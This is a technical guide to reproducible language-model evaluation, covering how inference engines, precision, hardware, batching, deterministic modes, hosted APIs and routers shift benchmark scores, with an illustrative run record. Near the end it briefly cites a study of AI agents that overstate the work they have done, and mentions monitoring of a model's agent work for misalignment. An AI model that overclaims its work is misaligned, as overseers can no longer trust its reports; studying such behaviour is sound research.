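| Attention backend | 2.3 (GSM8K, 256 questions) | Only one comparison | Qwen3-8B |
| GPU type, GPU count and batch size together, BF16 | SD 9.15 (AIME'24, 30 problems) | SD 0.4 to 2.3 on longer tests | Four models, 7B and 8B |
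| The same three settings, FP32 | SD 0.8 (LiveCodeBench) | SD under 0.5 | Four models, 7B and 8B |
| GPU type alone (H100 to L40), FP16 | 1.0 (GSM8K) | 0.2 | Two models, 7B and 8B |
| Batch size alone (1 to 4), FP16 | 0.5 (GSM8K) | 0.2 | Two models, 7B and 8B |
| FP8 quantization | 1.2 (average of seven tests) | Under 1 | 7B, 9B, 32B and 375B models |
| 4-bit quantization (NVFP4) | 4.5 (ANLI) | 0.8 | Clef-flash, 9B |
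| Sandbox resources in an agent test | 6 (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | Only one comparison | One Claude model |

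## What to record when you run the model yourself

Evaluators who run an open-weight model on their own machines can look up nearly every setting that changed scores in these experiments. Pape and colleagues ask them to report the engine and its version, the exact model file and its precision, the hardware, the decoding parameters, the relevant optimisation settings and how they handled the prompt template. Where possible, they also want a container or a list of fixed package versions. Verma organises a longer list into a run record, a structured file kept with the raw answers.

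Verma advises creating the record before the model starts, because a record pieced together afterwards can miss the setting that changed the score. When the run ends, the evaluator adds hashes of the outputs. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents. In practice, two files with the same hash are identical, so a reader can compare hashes to check that they have the right file.

The table gives two levels of detail. The minimum entry lets someone else set up a comparable run, and the full entry helps them find the cause if their score still differs.

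| Field | Minimum entry | Full entry adds |
|---|---|---|
| Model file | Repository and revision hash | Hashes of the weights, tokenizer and chat template |
| Engine | Name and release number | Source-code commit, local changes |
| Software environment | Exact package versions | Container digest |
| Launch settings | Full command and environment variables | Resolved configuration and startup log |
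| Precision | Format of weights and activations | Format of KV cache and running sums, quantization method |
| Hardware | Chip model, memory and number of chips | How the model was split, driver and CUDA versions |
| Optimisations | Attention backend, prefix caching, speculative decoding | CUDA graphs, compilation, chunked prefill, state of the cache at the start |
| Prompt and penalty defaults | Whether the engine added a start token, repetition penalty | Token numbers of a sample prompt, all decoding values as applied |
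| Batching | Cap on simultaneous sequences, parallel requests from the harness, other traffic | Cap on tokens per step, request order, log of running requests |

### The model file

A name like "Qwen3-8B" can refer to several versions of a model, because the developer can correct the tokenizer or the chat template (the pattern that turns a conversation into a single text for the model) without renaming it. Hugging Face, where most developers publish open weights, keeps a history of each model's repository. The label "main" points to the newest version, while a revision hash always points to the same one. Verma recommends an automatic check that fails any run whose record lists a changeable revision such as "main".

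Evaluators often run a converted or quantized copy of the developer's model, in which case the revision hash to report is the copy's. For their survey of papers, Pape and colleagues used a quantized copy of Qwen3-235B as a judge. They reported the engine version, vLLM 0.13.0, and named both the copy and the account that uploaded it, AIDXteam. Readers given only the name "Qwen3-235B" would have found different weights.

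### Engine version and software environment

"Latest" doesn't identify a version, because a month later it means a different one. The same option can also behave differently between versions. An older copy of SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* gives FlashAttention 3 as the default attention backend in deterministic mode. The current copy gives FlashAttention 3 as the default on NVIDIA's Hopper and older generations, but FlashInfer or Triton on the newer Blackwell. Someone who reran an old command on a Blackwell GPU with current software could therefore get different kernels.

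For an ordinary release, the release number is enough. A development build needs its commit, which identifies the exact state of the source code. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists its two engines as vLLM 0.26.0 and "a 2026 development version" of SGLang. The SGLang description doesn't identify the code without a commit. Some engines also have separate version numbers for the server and the library that calls it. Pape and colleagues list both for Ollama (server 0.13.5, library 0.6.1), since the library version alone would not identify the engine.

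The engine also depends on PyTorch and separate kernel libraries, each with its own version. A dependency file helps only if it fixes those versions, and Pape and colleagues caution that it may not. A container image packages the whole software environment, and its digest is a hash of the image. Evaluators should report the digest rather than a tag, since a tag can later point to a new image. The GPU driver is normally installed on the host machine, not in the container, so it needs its own entry.

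### Launch command and resolved configuration

The launch command contains the settings that the evaluator requested. The engine fills in the rest and sometimes overrides a request. For example, if the evaluator names no attention backend, SGLang tries to pick the fastest one for the chip and model, according to *Attention Backend*. In deterministic mode on some AMD chips, one backend needs a KV cache page size that is a multiple of 128 tokens, and SGLang changes any other page size to 128. A record copied from the command would then contain a page size that the engine never used.

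The same can happen to prompts. Ollama added a start token even though Pape and colleagues had set its "raw" option, which is meant to leave the prompt unchanged. An evaluator can catch this by comparing the engine's prompt token count with the tokenizer's. If the engine's count is one higher, the engine has probably added a token.

Blank sampling settings cause similar trouble. An engine from Modular takes each setting, including the repetition penalty, from the user's request if it is there, then from the model's own generation settings, and then from the engine's defaults. Two evaluators who leave the penalty blank may therefore run with different penalties if they have different revisions of the model. Writing "1.0" in both the request and the record avoids the problem.

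The record should include the command as typed, its environment variables, and the resolved configuration. The variables are easy to forget, but they can matter. For example, an environment variable switches on vLLM's batch-invariant mode, and it may not appear in the command. Engines print many of the resolved values when they start, so saving the startup log is an easy first step. Red Hat's guide to vLLM also lists the engine's collect-env command, which gathers information about the environment.

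### Precision

Salaria, Liu and Gonzalez (2025) note in *Meta-Metrics and Best Practices for System-Level Inference Performance Benchmarking* that an engine can convert a model published in BF16 to FP8 while loading it. The record should therefore state the format the engine actually used for the weights, the activations and the KV cache.

The most common bad entry is "auto". In vLLM, this setting runs BF16 models in BF16 but both FP16 and FP32 models in FP16. A reader who knows that the developer released FP32 weights could wrongly assume that the model ran in FP32. For the KV cache, "auto" means the same format as the model, according to Red Hat. A reader could work out both formats from the right version of the manual, but the evaluator can spare them this by recording the format used, such as "BF16".

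Verma's sample record contains "kv_dtype: auto", "torch: 2.x" and "cuda: 12.x". He marks the values as illustrative, but his suggested automatic check would accept all three, since it tests only for missing fields, changeable revisions, broken hashes and a missing scorer version. A better check would also reject "auto", "latest" and any version number ending in "x".

Some models need more than one precision label for the weights alone. *AgentPerfBench* (Lau, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of serving speed, reports two for its runs of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the 4-bit format MXFP4 for the expert layers and BF16 for the other tensors.

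The format of the running sums is the hardest entry to fill in, because it depends on the kernel and the chip, and many engines don't print it. If the evaluator can't find it, "unknown" is an acceptable entry. A specialist may still be able to work it out from the engine's commit and the chip.

### Chips and drivers

The entry for the chip should include its memory, because NVIDIA sells the A100 with 40 or 80 GB and the engine can fit more requests at once on the 80 GB version. It should also state how the evaluator split the model, because tensor parallelism divides individual sums between chips, while splitting by layers keeps each sum on one chip. Putting a complete copy of the model on each chip also keeps each sum on one chip, but each copy receives fewer requests at a time.

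Driver and CUDA versions are easy to mix up. Lau and colleagues give their environment as CUDA 12.8 and "NVIDIA driver 13.0". NVIDIA driver versions look like 550.90.07, so 13.0 is probably the newest CUDA version the driver supports, which NVIDIA's status tool prints next to the driver version. They were otherwise careful, logging the engine version, parallelism, context limit and launch configuration separately for every run. This mattered because some runs used vLLM 0.19.0 and others 0.19.1.

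### Attention backend, caching and speculative decoding

The attention backend can make answers vary even when the engine processes one request at a time. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) repeatedly gave Qwen3-8B the same prompt on an H100, with greedy decoding and a batch size of one. With the default backend, NVIDIA's cuDNN, they got more than one answer. In one case, a logit at the 280th token fell by a single BF16 step, from 24.625 to 24.5, and a different token then had the highest logit. When they turned cuDNN attention off, the repeated runs were bitwise identical. Reporting "batch size 1, temperature 0" without the backend therefore doesn't rule out variation between runs.

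A report should state at least whether prefix caching was on or off. It also helps to state whether the cache was empty at the start. If an evaluator repeats a benchmark without restarting the server, many of the prompts may already be in the cache, and the second run would then group its arithmetic differently from the first.

In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the main model checks them together. This can change the answer even with greedy decoding, because processing several tokens in one step instead of one changes the matrix shapes, which can alter the rounding. With exact arithmetic, the greedy answer would stay the same. The record should include the draft model's name and the number of tokens it proposes. CUDA graphs had small effects in the experiments above, so it is enough to record whether they were on or off.

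### Batching

With Hugging Face transformers, an evaluator typically puts a fixed number of prompts in each batch, so "batch size 16" means that the model processes 16 prompts together. The other prompts in a batch can still affect the output for a given prompt, because the software pads shorter prompts to the length of the longest. When Qi and colleagues changed only the other prompts in such padded batches, the generated text matched in 52.59 per cent of comparisons. The record should therefore include the order of the questions and whether the harness sorted them by length.

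vLLM and SGLang use continuous batching, so the number of requests in progress changes throughout the run and no single batch size exists. A report that gives "batch size 64" for such an engine could mean the engine's limit or the number of requests that the harness sent at once. Three entries describe the situation much better:

- **The cap on simultaneous sequences.** This is the most requests that the engine will advance in one step.
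- **The number of parallel requests.** The harness keeps at most this many questions in progress and sends a new one whenever an answer finishes.
- **Other traffic.** Requests from colleagues or from another experiment join the same batches.

Without other traffic, the largest possible batch is the smaller of the engine's cap and the number of requests the harness sends at once. If the cap is 256 and the harness sends 32 requests at a time, no batch will hold more than 32, and reporting 256 would overstate the maximum by a factor of eight. If the harness sends 500, the engine processes up to 256 at a time and the rest wait.

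Memory can lower the limit further. Verma started Qwen3-14B on one 80 GB H100 and let vLLM use 85 per cent of the memory, which left room in the KV cache for 245,088 tokens. That is enough for 119 sequences if each reserves 2,048 tokens, but only 7 if each reserves 32,768. A reasoning model that writes very long answers may therefore run in small batches however high the cap is. When memory runs out, an engine may pause a request, discard its cache and later recompute it. Xin and colleagues explain that recomputing the tokens together groups the arithmetic differently, so a pause can also change the answer. A count of these pauses is useful in the full entry.

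The full entry also includes the cap on tokens per step, which Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments* describes as a way to trade speed for throughput. The cap matters for rounding because the choice of kernel depends on the number of tokens in a step. Xin and colleagues traced several of these choices. In FlashAttention 3, the number of pieces a sum is split into depends on the batch, and on several GPUs, the method of combining partial results depends on the amount of data in the batch. When they changed only the load on a standard SGLang server, the answers to 33 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems changed.

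A reader can't reconstruct the exact batches from these records. The evaluator would also have to save when each request arrived and which requests shared each step, which Verma reserves for exact replay and for investigating unexplained differences. For an ordinary benchmark score, the three entries and a sentence about traffic are enough. Lau and colleagues give a good example of such a sentence when they state that no other serving workload shared the GPUs during measurement.

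### Deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang

Both engines now have a mode that eliminates the effect of batching. The table shows what each mode offers, based on vLLM's *Batch Invariance* and the current SGLang documentation.

| | vLLM | SGLang |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1 | --enable-deterministic-inference |
| Status | Beta | Supported, with limits by backend |
| Chips | NVIDIA from the A100 generation on, three AMD Instinct architectures, Intel GPUs | NVIDIA, AMD, Intel and Huawei Ascend, each with particular backends |
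| Models | A tested list that includes DeepSeek-V3 and R1, Qwen3, Llama 3 and gpt-oss | Examples for Qwen3-8B, Llama and Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Main limits | With tensor parallelism, some unusual layer sizes do not work | No prefix caching with the FlashInfer backend |
| Default seed | 0 | 42 |

The hardware requirements change quickly. An earlier version of vLLM's *Batch Invariance* required an H100 or newer, which excluded the A100. The separate edition for Huawei's Ascend chips requires a custom library and covers only the Atlas A2 and A3 products. An older copy of vLLM's *Reproducibility*, which documents version 0.10.2, offers no way to make the online server reproducible. Pape and colleagues tested that version.

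Xin and colleagues write the guarantee as a formula. A request's output is

*y* = *F*(*x*, *s*; *M*, *D*, *T*; *B*),

where *x* is the prompt, *s* the seed, *M* the model's code and weights, *D* the deployment (the engine build, the GPU and the parallelism), *T* the fixed choices of kernels, and *B* the state of the batch, including the other requests and the contents of the cache. Batch invariance means that changing *B* alone never changes *y*. The other terms are still in the formula, so a different GPU or engine version can give a different answer. The current version of vLLM's *Reproducibility* likewise limits the guarantee to the same hardware and the same vLLM version.

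A report on a run that used a deterministic mode must therefore still name the stack. Switching the mode on also changes other settings, so evaluators should save the resolved configuration afterwards. For example, with some BF16 models on recent NVIDIA chips, vLLM stops using PyTorch's compiler, and when it runs on several GPUs, it turns off some of the faster ways of combining their results. Evaluators should not expect a more accurate score, since the mode only makes one of the possible roundings repeatable.

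It is worth running a quick test on your own machine before claiming determinism. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`* (monishver11) describes a vLLM test that compared answers with and without speculative decoding while batch invariance was on. The answers should have matched, and did on other hardware, but the test sometimes failed on NVIDIA L4 GPUs. SGLang includes a test that repeats requests and counts the distinct answers, which should total one.

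The slowdown depends heavily on the workload. In September 2025, LMSYS measured SGLang's mode on sets of 256 requests. Most ran 25 to 45 per cent slower, with an average of 34.35 per cent. Xin and colleagues found much larger slowdowns in November 2026. On four H100s, the time per output token was 1.59 to 6.34 times the standard figure with SGLang's mode and 2.83 to 10.3 times with vLLM's. They tested Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B at loads up to the most that the standard engine could handle. In SGLang, each decoding step took only 1.36 to 2 times as long, so much of the larger slowdown probably came from requests waiting in a queue. An evaluator who runs a benchmark overnight cares about the total time and may see a slowdown closer to the lower figures.

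On a shared server, one user's request for deterministic output can slow everyone down. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a test in which only one of eleven requests needed a deterministic answer. The engine ran the whole batch through slower kernels, and throughput fell by 56 per cent.

Newer systems reduce the slowdown from batch invariance. Detent keeps the fast kernels but stops the batch from affecting which kernel the engine picks. Its time per token was 1.04 to 1.17 times the standard figure after tuning for each load. BlockLock instead keeps the batch shape constant, and it ran the same work 2.15 to 2.22 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode. Its guarantee holds only for a fixed batch size, so the record has to include that size.

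A simpler option for evaluators who use vLLM offline, without a server, is to set VLLM_ENABLE_V1_MULTIPROCESSING=0. This makes the scheduling deterministic, so the same requests in the same order should form the same batches. Rerunning only some of the questions would change the batches.

A report on an agent test with time limits should state the mode and the number of timeouts, because the slower speed alone can lower the score.

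### Tables made with several configurations

Many papers that compare models in one table describe only one serving configuration, even when the evaluators had to use several. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026), a test of spelling-level tasks such as counting letters, reports this better. It lists Qwen3.6-27B on vLLM in FP8, Gemma4-31B on vLLM in BF16 across two GPUs, GPT-OSS-20B on Ollama in MXFP4, and Nemotron-Cascade-2 on llama.cpp. It also explains that Ollama was the only stable choice for GPT-OSS-20B at the time.

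With this information, a reader can see which comparisons to treat with care. DeepSeek-R1-32B scored 0.697 overall and Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.690. FP8 alone could cause a gap that small, and the confidence intervals are far wider than the gap. GPT-OSS-20B leads the table by more than ten points, which is harder to attribute to the engine, but a reader would still want to know what repetition penalty Ollama applied.

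A column for the engine and precision solves the problem when the configurations differ. Pape and colleagues go further and recommend that researchers rerun a rival method on their own engine if the method's paper does not name the one it used. They also advise choosing the engine before the evaluation, since someone who tried several and kept the best result could raise a score without improving the model. They found no evidence that anyone has done this deliberately.

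### A worked record

The record below describes a run of Qwen3-8B on GSM8K. The versions, settings, hashes and scores are all invented for illustration, and hashes ending in dots are shortened.

```yaml
# ILLUSTRATIVE VALUES ONLY
run_id: gsm8k-qwen3-8b-017
created: 2026-11-16T09:12:04Z

model:
  repository: Qwen/Qwen3-8B
  revision: 3f9c1e7a52d04b8896ce71fa0db2354c8e6f1a97
  weights_sha256: 81c4e0...
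  tokenizer_sha256: d2097b...
  chat_template_sha256: 5be27d...

software:
  engine: vllm
  version: 0.26.0
  commit: a41d7c09e2...
  local_changes: none
  container_digest: sha256:c7710f...
  torch: 2.11.0
  cuda_runtime: "13.0"
  gpu_driver: 580.65.06

hardware:
  gpu: NVIDIA H100 SXM 80GB
  gpu_count: 1
  tensor_parallel: 1
  pipeline_parallel: 1

launch:
  environment: {VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT: "0"}
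  command: >
    vllm serve Qwen/Qwen3-8B
    --revision 3f9c1e7a52d04b8896ce71fa0db2354c8e6f1a97
    --max-model-len 8192
    --max-num-seqs 64
    --max-num-batched-tokens 8192
  startup_log_sha256: 09ab6e...

precision:
  weights: {requested: auto, used: bfloat16}
  activations: {requested: auto, used: bfloat16}
  kv_cache: {requested: auto, used: bfloat16}
  accumulation: unknown
  quantization: none

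optimisations:
  attention_backend: {requested: unset, used: FLASH_ATTN}
  prefix_caching: {requested: unset, used: true}
  cache_at_start: empty
  chunked_prefill: {requested: unset, used: true}
  cuda_graphs: {requested: unset, used: true}
  speculative_decoding: none

batching:
  max_sequences: 64
  max_tokens_per_step: 8192
  harness_parallel_requests: 32
  other_traffic: none
  request_order: dataset order
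  paused_requests: 0

prompt_and_decoding:
  start_token_added_by_engine: false
  repetition_penalty: 1.0
  temperature: 0
  seed: 0
  thinking_mode: false
  max_new_tokens: 2048

evaluation:
  dataset: gsm8k test, 1319 items
  dataset_revision: 7e04bd...
  harness: example-harness 1.4.2
  scorer: final-number exact match, v3

results:
  runs: 5
  accuracy_mean: 92.4
  accuracy_range: [92.1, 92.6]
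  answers_cut_off_per_run: 2
  infrastructure_errors: 0
  per_item_scores_sha256: 6f315a...
```

Where the evaluator let the engine choose a setting, the record includes both the request and the value used. The harness sent only 32 requests at a time, so the engine never reached its cap of 64. The record also includes the number of answers cut off by the length limit, because a low limit can sharply lower a score. In one of Verma's tests, Qwen3-8B scored 93.18 per cent on GSM8K with a limit of 1,024 tokens and 51.55 per cent with a limit of 256.

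A paper has room for much less. With the full record in a public repository, three sentences can carry the main facts of the same invented run:

> We ran Qwen3-8B (revision 3f9c1e7a) on the 1,319 GSM8K test problems with thinking mode off and with weights, activations and KV cache in BF16. We used vLLM 0.26.0 on one NVIDIA H100 80GB GPU with driver 580.65.06 and CUDA 13.0. The engine used FlashAttention, prefix caching and CUDA graphs, without speculative decoding or batch-invariant mode. It processed at most 64 sequences at once. Our harness sent 32 requests in parallel, and no other traffic shared the GPU. We used greedy decoding, a repetition penalty of 1.0, no added start token and a limit of 2,048 new tokens. Mean accuracy over five runs was 92.4 per cent (range 92.1 to 92.6). We publish the launch command, container digest, resolved configuration and results for each question.

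## What to record when the model is behind an API

Many evaluators send their questions to a model through an API (application programming interface), and a company's servers run the model and send back the answers. OpenAI and Anthropic offer their closed models this way, and many hosting companies do the same with open-weight models. Of the 200 inference engines that Pape and colleagues counted, 51 were managed platforms of this kind. Another 28 were routers, which pass each request on to one of several hosts.

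The API provider chooses the engine, chips, precision and batch size, and can change them between requests. Evaluators usually can't see these choices, so they can't record most of what they would for a self-hosted run. They can still save every request and response in full, along with the time.

### Fields for a hosted model

For managed services, Pape and colleagues ask for the provider, the exact model identifier, the evaluation date, all API parameters, and any model revision or system fingerprint that the service returns. The table adds details that help when two results differ.

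| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Service | Provider, endpoint, API type and version |
| Model | Identifier in the request, identifier in the response |
| Region and service tier | The values requested, and those returned if any |
| Time | Start and end of every request, in UTC |
| Request | The full text sent, with every parameter, including reasoning effort and output limit |
| Response | The raw response, with request ID, token counts, reason for stopping and any fingerprint |
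| Failures | Errors, timeouts, retries, conversations that the provider stopped |
| Engine, chips, precision, batching | What the provider discloses, otherwise "not disclosed" |

The exact identifier matters because some names are aliases that point to different models over time. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists changes to the model behind "chat-latest" on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November. A score from testing "chat-latest" in autumn 2026 could therefore come from any of three models.

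OpenAI also sells the same model at several speeds. It announced an Ultrafast tier for GPT-5.6 Sol that runs up to 14 times as fast as the standard one. The announcements give speeds and availability but not the chips or number formats behind each tier, so an evaluator can't assume that the tiers use the same ones. A setting's meaning can also change. On 30 July, OpenAI began handling requests tagged "priority" in a new Fast mode, so unchanged code got a different service from then on.

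Some models no longer support familiar settings. GPT-6 Astra, for example, doesn't accept a custom temperature or return log probabilities. A report on it should say that the temperature was not adjustable, since "temperature 0" would be wrong. OpenAI also monitors some of the model's agent work for misalignment and can stop a conversation for review. An agent test should count these stops separately from ordinary failures.

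Speed is worth logging even when nobody plans to report it. A sudden change may be the only outward sign that a host has moved a model to other hardware, though heavy traffic can cause a similar change. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a measurement study of hosted open-weight models, lists time to first token and total response time among its fields, along with the context limit and whether each answer was complete.

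When a provider does not disclose a setting, evaluators should mark it as unknown rather than leave the field blank. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shared format for evaluation results that distinguishes hosted platforms from local engines and marks unknown generation settings as missing. Readers can then tell whether the evaluator had no access to a setting or forgot to report it.

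### System fingerprints

A system fingerprint is a short code that some services attach to a response to identify the setup that produced it. OpenAI described its version in 2023 as an identifier for the current combination of weights, infrastructure and other configuration. The code changes when OpenAI changes the numerical configuration of its servers or when the user changes the request parameters, so evaluators should compare fingerprints only between requests with the same parameters.

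A matching fingerprint doesn't guarantee identical text. OpenAI described outputs with a fixed seed and constant parameters as "mostly" deterministic. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, promises only its best effort and warns that results are generally less repeatable with a larger output limit. The fingerprint also doesn't show which engine or chip the provider used.

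A service can return several fingerprints for one model during the same period. In *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user reports sending four requests to gpt-3.5-turbo and getting one fingerprint three times and another once. The provider may have been running two configurations at once, so a new fingerprint doesn't prove that it has just updated the model. Evaluators should log the fingerprint for every request and report how often each one appeared, because recording only the first would hide any others.

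Fingerprints have become less useful for OpenAI's newer models, and the company has archived its fingerprint guide. A user reports in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* that OpenAI has deprecated the seed in its older Chat Completions API and does not offer it in the newer Responses API. GPT-6 Astra can use tools only through the Responses API, so most agent tests of that model cannot set a seed. Microsoft's documentation still describes both the seed and the fingerprint but labels the feature a preview. Documentation can lag behind the service, so it is best to check the raw responses for the fingerprint field and write "none returned" if it is absent.

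### Changes in a developer's own service

Getting a model directly from its developer avoids differences between hosts, but the developer's service can still change. On 9 September 2025, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on the company's status page, reported two faults that had lowered the quality of some Claude answers. One had affected Claude Sonnet 4 since 5 August, five weeks earlier. The company described three overlapping faults in Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025):

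- **Misrouted requests.** Some Sonnet 4 requests went to servers that Anthropic had set up for a longer context window. The problem grew after a load-balancing change on 29 August. In the worst hour it affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports.
- **Corrupted output.** A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. An answer in English could suddenly contain Thai or Chinese characters.
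- **Faulty token selection.** A code change exposed a compiler bug on the TPUs. Some steps of the calculation used BF16 and others FP32, and they could disagree about which token was most probable.

The third fault was a precision problem like those in the experiments above, but it affected paying customers. Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and that all three faults were bugs.

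The model's name stayed the same throughout. Anthropic's routing was also "sticky", so once a user's request had gone to the wrong type of server, that user's later requests were likely to go there too. One evaluator's run could therefore have suffered badly while another's on the same afternoon was unaffected. The routing fault was also much rarer on Amazon's and Google's clouds than on Anthropic's own API. If a paper reports only "Claude Sonnet 4, August 2025", readers cannot judge whether the faults affected its results. Reporting the request times and the platform would at least narrow the possibilities.

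OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026, and on 25 September it fixed an image-encoding bug that had made both models worse at understanding images. It advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. Anyone who tested the models on images in their first three days should report the test date and preferably repeat the test.

### How much hosts differ

Several companies can serve the same open-weight model, so evaluators can compare them with each other and with a trusted copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin made an early systematic attempt in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). They sampled many answers from a host and from a reference copy of the model, then used a statistical test to decide whether the two sets could have come from the same distribution. In summer 2024 they tested 31 endpoints serving four Llama models, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had released.

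Model developers now run such checks themselves. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, built a verifier for tool calls, the structured requests a model sends to software. The verifier sends a fixed set of prompts to a host and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's official API, according to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*. It measures how often the model calls a tool and whether its calls have the right format.

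Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* reports results from 15 November 2025 for Kimi K2 Thinking. The model made 1,958 tool calls on Moonshot's standard service, 1,984 on its faster Turbo service and 1,703 on the hosting company Fireworks. Every call was correctly formatted. The test used temperature 1, so some variation is normal, but the difference in the number of calls between Fireworks and the standard service was about ten times the difference between Moonshot's own two services.

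Mistakes by users and hosts can look like faults in the model. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many complaints about low benchmark scores to wrong decoding parameters. The company then enforced a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 in thinking mode on its own API, but it still found differences between that API and other hosts that these settings did not explain. The newer version of its verifier therefore first tests whether a host enforces the parameters. It also includes the 2025 AIME problems, because long answers can reveal cache bugs and quantization losses that short tests miss. Moonshot sells access to Kimi and so competes with the hosts it checks, but it has published most of the tests for others to run.

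The prompt template can also differ between hosts. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes using the verifier to debug Kimi K2's tool calls on vLLM, and advises users to get a copy of the model with the chat template Moonshot updated after a particular commit. Two hosts could both correctly say they serve Kimi K2 on vLLM at the same precision and still build different prompts from the same request.

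The testing company Artificial Analysis has compared hosts of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b since 2025. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports its first results, from 32 runs of AIME 2025 on each host. Six hosts each had a median score of 93.3 per cent. Microsoft Azure scored 80 per cent because its old version of vLLM ignored the requested reasoning effort and always used the medium setting. The lowest score, 36.7 per cent, came from CompactifAI, which sells compressed versions of models.

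Several scores changed within days as hosts fixed their problems. The table also includes newer figures from Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*. These come from different tests and are percentages of the score on a reference copy, so they can't be subtracted from the AIME scores.

| Host | Median AIME score, first results | Median AIME score, 20 August 2025 | Percentage of reference score, November 2026 |
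|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras | 93.3 | 93.3 | 92 |
| Together AI | 93.3 | 93.3 | 81 |
| Groq | 86.7 | 93.3 | 90 |
| Amazon | 83.3 | 80.0 | 104 |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0 | 93.3 | 97 |
| Google Vertex | Not tested | 83.3 | 78 |

Amazon ranked among the lowest hosts in 2025 and the highest in 2026. The median across the 15 hosts in the newer comparison was 98 per cent of the reference score, but a few hosts were far below it. Small differences, including scores above 100 per cent, may be noise.

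Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the newer comparison in August. It runs each model's official weights on its own machines at the developer's recommended precision, then gives the same questions to each host. Tests of tool use, difficult academic questions and recall from long documents count equally. The *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology* specifies 3 to 10 repeats per test and a 95 per cent confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the reference score. It also gives the reference setup, which for gpt-oss-120b was SGLang 0.5.13.post1 on eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs.

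Most of the large gaps that the company explains had ordinary causes. Some hosts of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 cut answers off before the model had finished reasoning, and the strictest of them scored half the reference or less on the academic questions. Some hosts of gpt-oss-120b handled tool calls badly and scored 22 per cent on the tool-use test, against 37 per cent for the reference. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro had scores that were statistically indistinguishable from the reference. Similarly, a few hidden defaults caused the largest score differences on self-hosted engines.

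Hosts with low scores generally produced fewer output tokens, and the lowest-scoring hosts of GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b produced about half as many as the reference. An evaluator can therefore catch some serious problems just by checking token counts and the reasons for stopping.

### Routers

A router also chooses which host serves each request, and the evaluator may not see that choice. OpenRouter, a popular router, spreads requests across a model's top hosts by default to keep the service available. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models taking a graduate economics exam, found two endpoints for DeepSeek R1 in OpenRouter's public list, one limited to 4,096 output tokens and the other to 16,000. A response that needs 6,000 tokens can finish only on the second. The study excluded at least one host for each of twelve models.

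Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026), in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, measured how much models' answers vary when requested through OpenRouter. They asked eight models, served by 33 hosts, to classify the ideology of sentences from British party manifestos, 100 times per sentence at temperature 0. Depending on the model, between 26 and 92 per cent of sentences got the same label every time. On the researchers' own hardware, all the labels were repeatable.

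For five of the eight models, most of the variance came from repeated requests to the same host, so choosing a single host would not have solved the problem. The measure is strict, since one odd label in 100 disqualifies a sentence, and the totals in each category may have varied much less. But evaluators still need repeated runs even when they name the host.

Pape and colleagues ask evaluators who use a router to report its name and version, the routing policy, the host and model behind each request, and whether retries and fallbacks were on. A retry sends a failed request again, and a fallback sends it to a different host. In the November 2026 comparison, 31.6 per cent of requests to gpt-oss-120b on DeepInfra failed because of errors, rate limits or timeouts, compared with 0.0 per cent on four other hosts. With fallbacks on, a run meant for DeepInfra could have received many of its answers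 from other hosts.

The record should also include the quantization each host declares, though two hosts that declare the same quantization may still behave differently. A 2025 paper, *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, reported that DeepSeek R1 often wrote hard-to-read reasoning. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* reran the paper's GPQA experiments with the same code, changing only the host, from Targon to Novita. Both hosts appeared to use FP8. The average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.30. In the original results, 29.4 per cent of examples scored above 7, while none scored above 5 in the rerun. Arun Jose, who wrote the 2025 paper, accepted that bad inference setups had contaminated his results.

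A larger sample doesn't necessarily remove such errors, because routers don't assign hosts at random. Suppose an evaluator tests a model without a safety prompt on Monday and with one on Tuesday, and the router sends most requests to a different host on the second day. Any difference between the hosts will look like an effect of the prompt, however many questions the test contains.

The safest setting is a list of permitted hosts with one entry and no fallbacks. If that host goes down, the run stops instead of continuing on another host without notice. A list of forbidden hosts is weaker because the router can still send requests to any other host, including ones added later.

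*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), a study of agents that overstate the work they have done, is a good example. It tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on Baidu and Novita, and Qwen3.8-27B on Alibaba and Novita. Each run used a single host with fallbacks off, and there were ten runs per scenario on each host. The researchers checked the host names returned during all 200 runs and found that no run had used more than one host. They published separate results for each host and described the combined result as applying to a fixed mixture of hosts.

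### Checking a service from outside

An evaluator with no inside access can test whether a service stayed the same during a run by sending it the same check prompts several times:

1. Fix the model identifier, host, region and service tier, and turn fallbacks off.
2. Choose about 20 check prompts that resemble the benchmark. If it uses tools, images or long reasoning, some of the check prompts should too.
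3. Send each prompt 50 times before the run, 50 times spread through it and 50 times afterwards, with the same settings as the benchmark.
4. Compare how often each answer appears in the three periods.
5. Repeat the checks on another date, together with the benchmark itself if the result is important.

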